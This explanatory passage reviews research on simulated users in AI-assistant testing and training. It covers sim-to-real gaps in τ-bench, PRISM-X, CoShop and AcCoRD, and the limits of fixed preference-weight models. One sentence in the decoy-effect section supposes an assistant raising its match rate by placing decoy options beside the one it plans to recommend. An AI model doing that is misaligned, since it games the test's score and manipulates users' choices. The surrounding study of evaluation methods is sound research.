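Most other comparisons with real people use simulated users voiced by a language model, so their findings apply only indirectly to users defined by weights. The closest match between people and their simulated counterparts is in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), which invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. One was a general-purpose model, one was further trained on many people's ratings, one was trained on the participant's own ratings as well, and one had a description of the participant in its prompt.

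The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play each participant, using that person's demographic details and their own description of their values and how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking.

| | Correlation with people's overall ratings of the assistants' strength | Picks the person's favourite |
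|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ranks the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holds its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| The person's own scores, compared with their ranking | – | 68.8% |
| Chance | – | 25% |

The strength estimates in the first column come from a statistical model fitted to all the rankings. The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because there were only four assistants and people clearly preferred two of them to the other two. When GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it put the top two in the wrong order.

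A simulator can get the overall ranking of assistants right without containing any information about individual preferences. After the first response, people chose the four assistants 31.8%, 28.5%, 22.0% and 17.7% of the time. A program that picked each person's favourite at random in those proportions would reproduce the ranking, but it would match a given person's choice only 26% of the time. It would be useless for testing an assistant that should learn what each user wants.

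Averaging also hid GPT-4o's strong bias towards the assistant listed first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. The researchers shuffled the order, so the bias favoured no assistant overall, but it made many individual rankings wrong.

People weren't fully consistent either. Each participant ranked the four conversations and also scored each one from 0 to 100, but their favourite was the same by both methods only 68.8% of the time. Ordinary human inconsistency may plausibly explain a good part of the disagreement in the flight experiment too. However, the assistants were often close in quality, which makes it harder to pick the same favourite twice than it would be with three very different flights.

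The simulated participants were more flattering and more polished than real people and raised more generic topics, such as remote work. They also drew more opinionated and more specific answers from the assistants than real people did. A test with such participants measures how an assistant behaves with unusually agreeable users, and the assistant may behave differently with other people.

### Absolute scores in customer service

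Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with real people. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks whether it made the right changes to a database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

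The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give complete information early. When the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach, while people often complained. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

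Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the simulator could matter almost as much as changing the agent. With the same agent, success on the shopping tasks was 67.0% when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A tester who compared two agents with a different simulated customer for each could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

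People in four countries also played the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty equally. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates at these levels were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. These averages are close, but at a typical level the two success rates differed by 15 percentage points. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with GPT-4o, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

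The result on the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o, which has a 17% chance of failing all five runs of a task with a true success rate of 30%. Some of these tasks would therefore have looked easier if GPT-4o had tried them again. This can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The average for all the shopping tasks was about 68%, so repeating those runs would be more likely to raise the success rate than lower it.

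Differences between groups of people also limit how closely any simulator could match them. Zhou and colleagues collected three sets of human results on the same tasks, and success rates differed between sets by about 8 points on average. By a similar measure, the best simulators differed from people by about 10 points, so they were nearly as close to people as one group of people was to another. GPT-5.1 differed from people by 17 points.

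The errors were larger for some groups than for others. Among US participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A simulator could therefore look acceptable in an overall comparison with people even if it was much less accurate for some of them.

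Neither study shows how often these errors would rank two agents in the wrong order. If every agent gained the same 10 points from easy customers, the ranking would stay the same. But an agent that is especially good with vague or annoyed customers would get little credit for it in a test where the simulated customers are neither.

### Training on simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training on a simulator helps people, which a ranking of existing assistants can't show. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they trained copies of the same small language model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement.

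In the simplest design, the simulated user was a language model told to play a person. In another, the researchers first trained that model on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The assistants' training was otherwise the same.

| | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the imitator of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-player (68.5 before training) | 88.5 | 88.7 |
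| Score with the imitator (60.9 before training) | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points in conversations with its training partner, but people liked it no better than the original. The two trained assistants would have scored equally well in a test with the role-player alone, although people preferred the other one 57.3% of the time. Testing both with the imitator of real users revealed the difference without any new human participants.

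Using a larger language model produced significantly better assistants when the model was the imitator, but not when it was the role-player. Giving the role-player varied personalities and realistic opening messages helped, but the resulting assistants were still worse than those produced with the imitator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trained simulated users on real conversations, but taught them to evaluate the assistant as well as to write messages. These simulated users' ratings followed human ratings more closely than those of simulators that had only been told whom to play.

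Training on users defined by preference vectors worked better than training with the role-player. Qiu and colleagues' flight models trained only on simulated users who made no mistakes and came from an unrealistic population, yet they learned from real people's picks. The models probably managed this because they had learned a fairly general skill, weighing several picks together, which depends less on realistic behaviour than holding a conversation does. But nobody in the flight experiment used the trained assistants to book a trip, so it shows only that training improved predictions of people's choices. This is a narrower result than Suh and colleagues', which came from preferences people expressed after working with the assistants.

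### When a correct inference does not help

The case for applying results from simulated users to real ones also depends on the assumption that an assistant serves people better when it knows more about what they want. This is reasonable for flights, where the assistant only has to recommend the flight the user would pick, but less certain for written answers, where it must also decide when and how to use what it knows.

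In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five language models facts about real WildChat users that most of the study's human judges considered relevant to a request. The judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than ordinary ones, even though the models hadn't needed to work out which facts mattered. But the judges were rating answers meant for other people, who might have valued them more.

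Language models were poor substitutes for these judges. They rated the personalised answers more highly than people did, and several gave extra credit when an answer explicitly mentioned a fact about the user. Asked which facts were relevant to a request, the models selected 40% to 60%, while each person selected about 20%. Agreement averaged 0.60 between models and 0.30 between models and people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a tester swaps one language model for another and gets the same result, that result may therefore reflect only an error the models share.

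Automatic scores can also differ from users' judgments of whether the assistant succeeded. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and they rated 33% of those it marked as successes as failures or only partly successful. Some of these people were probably mistaken, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record in the database. But a customer can tell when an agent solved the problem in a way the test's designers hadn't allowed for.

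## What a fixed list of weights cannot represent

A preference vector describes a user whose liking for an option rises or falls in a straight line with each feature. The effects of the features add up, and the weights stay the same whatever else is on offer and whatever the assistant says. Real people depart from this in many ways, and testers can build most of the departures into a simulated user by adding features or rules. But every addition makes the list of possible users longer, so the ideal Bayesian assistant has to check more candidates and distinguish between them using the same few picks.

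### A favourite value in the middle

Suppose three flights are alike except that they leave at 6:00, 12:00 and 22:00. If 6:00 counts as 0 and 22:00 as 1, noon is 0.375. With a weight of w on departure time, the flights' utilities are 0, 0.375w and w. A user takes the last flight if w is positive and the first if w is negative. If w is zero, all three tie and the user picks at random, taking the noon flight a third of the time. No weight makes noon the favourite, though many travellers would choose it. Psychologists call a favourite value like this an *ideal point*. Shoe size is another example, since most people want a size between the smallest and the largest.

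This gap can make an assistant worse than guessing. Suppose a traveller cares only about leaving near the middle of the day's range, and departure times vary finely. Of three flights, the middle one suits this traveller best half the time, and the earliest and latest a quarter of the time each. An assistant that always recommends the earliest flight, or always the latest, is therefore right 25% of the time, while guessing is right a third of the time.

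Testers can fix this by giving the user an ideal level for each feature and lowering utility with distance from it. A feature with 11 levels then has 11 possible ideal levels, each with a weak or strong weight, plus indifference, which makes 23 possibilities instead of five. Ideal levels at the ends of the scale reproduce the old likes and dislikes. Of the four flight features, stops have only three levels and so seven possibilities. Using ideal levels for all four therefore increases the number of possible users from 624 to 23³ × 7 − 1 = 85,168.

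A computer can check 85,168 users quickly, but five picks provide at most 5.5 nats of information, and identifying one user among that many takes 11.4. Five picks were already too few to identify every original user.

A simpler repair is to add the square of departure time as a fifth feature. A user with a weight of 1 on departure time and −1 on its square likes 14:00 best. Utility is still a weighted sum, so the Bayesian program needs no other change, and there are only 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 users. But with the five allowed weights, the only possible favorite times between the earliest and latest departures are 10:00 and 14:00.

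Adding the squares of features also lets a simulated user prefer a compromise. Suppose a traveller dislikes both high prices and long flights and can choose between flights with price and duration of (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.55). If the traveller has only one weight for price and one for duration, the third flight is always worse than the average of the other two, so at least one of them beats it. But someone who finds very long or very expensive flights almost unbearable might still choose the third. Weights of −1 on the squares alone can represent this preference, because they give the third flight a utility of −0.605 and each of the others −0.68.

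### Strict priorities

Some travellers take the cheapest flight and look at stops only if prices are equal. They prefer a two-stop flight at a price of 0.3 to a nonstop flight at 0.4, but prefer the nonstop flight when both cost 0.3. Weights can reproduce this only if one step of price (0.1) outweighs the whole range of stops (1), so the price weight must be more than ten times the stops weight. The flight test allows a ratio of at most two. A weight of zero on stops gets the first choice right but makes the second random, because the two flights score the same.

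The opposite order, stops first and then price, is almost achievable. One stop is worth 0.5 on its scale, so the weight on stops only has to be slightly more than twice the weight on price. Longer orders need much larger weights. For price, then duration, then departure time, then stops, weights of 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 would be enough. If prices could be arbitrarily close together, no weights would be large enough.

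Adding strict-priority users to the population only doubles the number of candidates, from 624 to 1,248. Each such user has an ordered list of one to four features and a direction for each, which makes 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 632 users, but the eight who care about a single feature are already in the population. Leaving out strict-priority users also does less harm than leaving out ideal points. An assistant that models the price-then-stops traveller as caring only about price will still recommend the right flight about 93% of the time, because ties on price are uncommon.

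In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a looser version of this kind of choice, called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks one desirable aspect, such as "nonstop", with a probability that depends on its importance, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Suppose "cheap" has a 60% chance of coming up first and "nonstop" a 40% chance, and the options are a cheap one-stop flight and an expensive nonstop one. If the tester adds an exact copy of the cheap flight, the two copies split the 60% and the nonstop flight keeps its 40%. Under softmax choice, the nonstop flight's chance would fall to 25%. A Bayesian program can still calculate the probability of each pick by going through every order in which the aspects could come up. But the testers must also decide what this traveller counts as cheap, or the program must infer it.

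Tversky had earlier studied circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These can arise when someone chooses between two flights by price, unless the prices differ by 0.1 or less, in which case they choose by duration.

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because each is shorter and only slightly more expensive, but prefers A to C because the price difference is now too large to ignore. No utility function can reproduce these choices, however many features it has, because A's utility would have to be both lower and higher than C's. In Tversky's 1969 experiments, some participants chose similarly between gambles, taking the larger prize when the odds of winning were close and the better odds when the gap was wide. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in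 2011 that much of the evidence for circular preferences also fits people whose preferences are consistent at any moment but vary between occasions.

A tester can program the circular rule, but that rule doesn't determine which flight the simulated user picks when offered all three, so the user needs another rule. Regret is also undefined, because no flight is best.

### Features that depend on each other

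In a weighted sum, a change in one feature changes the total by the same amount whatever the other features are. The eight-feature version of the flight test gives layover duration and stops separate weights, but a long layover matters only on a flight that has a stop. If the testers drew the two features independently, some nonstop flights would have long layovers, and a user who dislikes layovers would avoid those flights for no reason. In this case, testers can easily fix the problem by setting the layover to zero on every nonstop flight.

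Other cases need a new weight. Suppose a traveller wants long flights to leave early, so as to arrive before night, and short flights to leave late, after work. A single weight on departure time can't represent this, because it would have to be negative for long flights and positive for short ones. Adding a feature that multiplies departure time by duration solves the problem. With a weight of 0.5 on departure time and −1 on the product, the effective weight on departure time is 0.5 minus the duration, which changes sign halfway up the duration scale.

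Adding a product of two features multiplies the number of candidate users by about five. Four features form six pairs, and including all six products gives 5¹⁰ − 1 users, or nearly ten million. Eight features form 28 pairs, which gives about 10²⁵ users, too many to list. Testers would then have to approximate the ideal assistant or include only the interactions they consider plausible.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions conditional preference networks as an alternative. These store statements such as "if the flight is long, leaving early is better, other things being equal". Most people could state preferences of this kind about their own travel. But the statements don't cover trade-offs, such as whether an early flight is better than a later one that costs less, so a network often doesn't determine which option the user would pick.

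### How a third option changes the choice between two

The best-known evidence against fixed weights comes from Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among products described by two numbers. One of the six product types was beer, with a price for six bottles or cans and an average quality score from a blind tasting:

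| Beer | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy is worse than the target and no cheaper, but it costs less than the competitor. Hardly anyone should want it, and the 93 students who took part in a follow-up had picked decoys only 2% of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups of students, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. One car's share went from 44% to 66%.

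Users with fixed weights can't produce this result. If each user picks the option with the highest utility, adding a decoy that nobody wants changes nothing. Under softmax choice, the decoy takes a little probability from both other options, so the target's share falls. No mixture of such users can raise the target's share either, so differences between the students can't explain the increase. Huber and colleagues point out that elimination by aspects can't produce the increase either.

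The effect was smaller when the same people made both choices. When the 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% before. The researchers suspect that many simply repeated their earlier answers. Later experimenters often failed to find the effect when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number. Flight listings consist mostly of numbers, so the effect could well matter when people choose flights. Decoys would also be common in the flight test, because for a user who cares about all four features, one of two randomly drawn flights is at least as good as the other on every feature about 22% of the time.

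One possible fix is to rescale each feature within the option set, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Consider a user with a weight of −1 on price and 1 on quality. With only the target and competitor available, both beers have a utility of 0, so the user picks the target half the time. Adding the decoy makes quality run from 40 to 70, so the target's rescaled quality becomes 0.33 and its utility rises to 0.33. The competitor's utility stays at 0, so the user always picks the target.

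This repair needs no extra weights, and even an assistant that doesn't know whether a user rescales in this way has only 1,248 candidates to check. But the rule doesn't fit the experiment well. It predicts that a decoy with a quality of 30 should help the target more than one with a quality of 40, because the lower-quality decoy stretches the scale further. Huber and colleagues tested both kinds of decoy and found that the gain, about 13 points, did not depend on how far the decoy stretched the range. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) lists context effects in both laboratory and field data and proposes a different rule, which compares the options' attributes in pairs. The testers' choice of rule matters because an ideal assistant with the wrong rule would misread picks from sets that contain decoys.

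Context effects also make the answer key harder to define. If a person picks the target with the decoy on the screen and the competitor without the decoy, the tester has to decide which choice shows what the person wants. An assistant that selects the options could raise its match rate by adding decoys next to the option it plans to recommend.

### Preferences formed during the conversation

The simulated users described so far know what they want before the assistant arrives. Many psychologists think people often work out their preferences when asked for them, and that the answer depends on how they are asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets in 1971. Many people chose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher selling price on the second bet. A user with fixed utilities would choose the bet they priced higher.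 Slovic later called working out preferences when asked "the construction of preference," and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne applied the idea to shoppers in 1998.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turned it into a simulated user called CoPref. The user has a target item, and the target's value on each feature is what the user would prefer. At first, though, the user is aware of only some of these preferences. The others fall into three groups, and the assistant needs a different action to bring out each:

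- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
- *Experience features*, such as a neckline, need an example, because the user recognises what they like on seeing it.
- *Credence features*, such as the difference between two fabrics, need a technical explanation.

A feature can belong to different groups for different users. To check the design, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned each about ten features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and 44% needed both kinds of help. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These results support the claim that people can't answer every question about what they want. They are weaker evidence that the help formed lasting preferences, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference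 and did not test whether people later chose sweaters that matched their answers.

In CoShop, the test built on CoPref, 300 simulated users shop for clothes, films and books. Each user's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the preferences they have become aware of. The score is the share of users who pick their target.

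Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time in CoShop. None of the five models scored above 56% in any of CoShop's three areas. Much of Claude's drop comes from having to find out what the user wants in five turns. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with two kinds of user is a fairer measure of the effect of unformed preferences. It scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

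The models asked many questions and showed examples, but almost never explained a technical feature. They also described their examples too briefly. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 Mini's item descriptions with full feature lists, its score rose from 36% to 46%. Sometimes the assistant found the right item but the user didn't recognise it. GPT-5.2 included the target among its recommendations for 65% of clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it.

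CoPref's users still have fixed preferences, which they can become more aware of during the conversation but never forget or revise. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest that it makes the users easier to help. It also means that the assistant gets no credit for showing a customer something they would have liked better than what they bought.

A similar user could be built with preference weights if the tester fixed the whole vector but switched on each weight only when the user became aware of that feature. With four features, there are 16 possible sets of active weights, so the Bayesian assistant would track up to 16 × 624 = 9,984 combinations. The order of events would also matter, because each pick would reflect only the weights active at the time. Suppose a traveller who has never thought about layovers picks a cheap flight with a long one. An assistant that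 assumes every weight is active will conclude that this person doesn't mind waiting, and may rule out their true preferences. The assistant's messages also change how the user will choose later, so finding the best message would require planning several turns ahead, which is much harder than updating probabilities after a pick.

### Preferences that give way or change

*AcCoRD* includes two kinds of preference that a shopper can compromise on. A shopper may want a protein powder free of genetically modified ingredients but still be 4/10 satisfied with one that contains them. Other preferences are impossible to satisfy. If the shopper wants strawberry flavour and it is out of stock, they accept vanilla once the assistant tells them. The preferences that simulated users reveal only when something relevant is mentioned represent wants that people discover along the way, such as realising they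 need checked luggage when they see a fare that includes it.

Five models played the assistant. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. In shopping, it scored about 0.8 out of 1 on ordinary preferences that the user hadn't mentioned at first, but only 0.23 on preferences that the assistant had to trigger by mentioning something relevant. *AcCoRD* concludes that these triggered preferences were the hardest kind in both settings, but its travel scores don't support that. In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.61 on impossible ones, and two other models also scored at least as high on triggered preferences as on impossible ones.

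A fixed utility function can represent most of this behaviour. Partial satisfaction is a smaller weight, and a shopper who wants strawberry but accepts vanilla gives strawberry a higher utility than vanilla. The script also fixes the triggered preferences in advance. The conversation mainly changes what the user reveals and when.

Fixed weights cannot represent a real change of preference. Suppose a traveller takes the cheaper of two flights in the first round, is promoted, and takes the faster one when the same two flights appear in the fifth round. A user with fixed weights who makes no mistakes could choose this way only if the two flights scored equally, so the ideal assistant would either conclude that they did or treat the second choice as a mistake.

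Testers can allow for change by giving the user a small probability, δ, of drawing a new vector before each round. Before using each new pick, the Bayesian assistant then multiplies the probability of every vector by 1 − δ and adds δ/624. This takes almost no computing time, but it makes old evidence less valuable. If δ is 10%, the chance that the user has kept the same vector from the first round to the fifth is only 66%. The formula also assumes that changes come at random. If people change because of what the assistant shows them, testers need a model of that influence, and they must decide whether the assistant should serve people's earlier wishes or their later ones.

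### Options that cannot be ranked

All these repairs except the circular rule and the preference networks still give each option a single number at the moment of choice. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

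*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives a more modest case. Someone finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better to them than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. If each drink's utility were a single number, the coffee and the first tea would have the same utility and the more fragrant tea a higher one, so the person should prefer the more fragrant tea to the coffee, but they don't.

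A sceptic could reply that the person doesn't know which drink is better. Chang thinks this is less plausible for taste than for careers, because people are usually the best judges of what tastes good to them. Another explanation is that the person doesn't notice small differences, as with cups of coffee that contain slightly different amounts of sugar. A noticing threshold can reproduce the person's choices after a single improvement. Suppose the person notices only utility differences of at least 0.08, and the first tea has a utility of 0, the coffee 0.05 and the better tea 0.10. The person notices the difference between the teas but not between either tea and the coffee. This explanation fails if the tea improves noticeably twice and the person still doesn't prefer it to the coffee. The best and worst teas are then at least 0.16 apart, so the coffee can't be less than 0.08 from both.

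Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Raz concludes that the options are incomparable. Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo seem hard to rank for creativity, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of small improvements leads from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. She thinks no single small step could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Boot also sides with Raz. Both views imply, first of all, that a tester needs more than one utility per option.

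Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people do have such gaps in their preferences. One way to model this is to give a simulated user two preference vectors and let the user prefer one option only if it scores higher under both. Take a traveller with the vectors (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1) for price and duration, and flights at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The cheap flight scores higher under the first vector and the fast one scores higher under the second, so the traveller prefers neither. If the cheap flight's price falls to 0.1, its score improves under both vectors, but the fast flight still scores higher under the second, so the traveller still has no preference between them.

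Allowing any one or two of the 624 vectors gives 195,000 possible users, which a program can still check. Allowing any number of vectors gives about 10¹⁸⁸, which is too many to check. The tester also needs a rule for what the user does when the vectors disagree, and should probably accept either flight as correct. Another proposal is to give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang argues that ranges can't represent options that are on a par, so using them would suit Raz's view better than hers.

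### Reasons behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a preference is only an ordering of options and leaves out the reasons for it. Two travellers might both have a weight of −1 on duration, one because sitting hurts her back and the other because he wants to get home to his children. They would make the same choices in the flight test. But if they were offered a longer flight with a bed, the first might accept and the second refuse, and their weights would not explain the difference.

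A tester could add "comfort" and "time at home" as features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps, but give two reasons why it isn't enough. First, adding up features assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Second, many values are not simple measurements. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. This could describe the two travellers better, but the tester would have to specify every stage before calculating an ideal answer. If a language model made the evaluations instead, the answer key would depend on that model's output.

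They also question whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They propose that an assistant with a broad role should instead be held to the standard of what a good assistant would do, partly because preferences change and conflict across situations. A perfect match rate is weak evidence that an assistant meets that standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that common training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. The flight test does not treat preferences as uniform, since its 624 vectors represent very different ones, but it does treat them as unchanging.

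### The case for a simple user

Qiu and colleagues call their simulated users "highly simplified" and note that people's preferences may change over time and that people don't always choose what is best for them. The simplicity helps narrow down why a language model fails. Because the user's wants never change and all the features are on the screen, a model that doesn't improve over five rounds must be failing to learn from the user's picks or to use what it has learned.

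More realistic tests make failures harder to explain. A low score in CoShop can come from a poor search, a missing explanation, a badly written recommendation or an error in the simulator. The simulator uses a language model to work out which features the assistant asked about, and Saracay and colleagues found that the model was right for only 74% of questions. Some assistants may therefore have asked a good question and received no credit for it.

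Weights may still suit a task like booking flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to learning a single reward function outside narrow tasks where people will trade their values against each other. Choosing between a $100 flight with two stops and a $370 flight with one is close to that kind of task. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also showed in 1974 that weighted sums often predict human judgments well, even when people don't reach those judgments by adding things up. Their explanation holds only when more of each feature is consistently better or consistently worse, which is true of price for most people but not of departure time.

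Testers can find out how much each simplification matters by changing one at a time, as *B-Pref* did with its teachers' mistakes. They could keep the 624 vectors, add travellers with a favourite departure time, and run the same language models again. They would compare the models with two ideal assistants, one that allows for favourite times and one that assumes a straight-line preference for earlier or later departures. If a model trained only on the original users did better with the new travellers than the second assistant, it would have learned something more general than the rule that produced its training examples.
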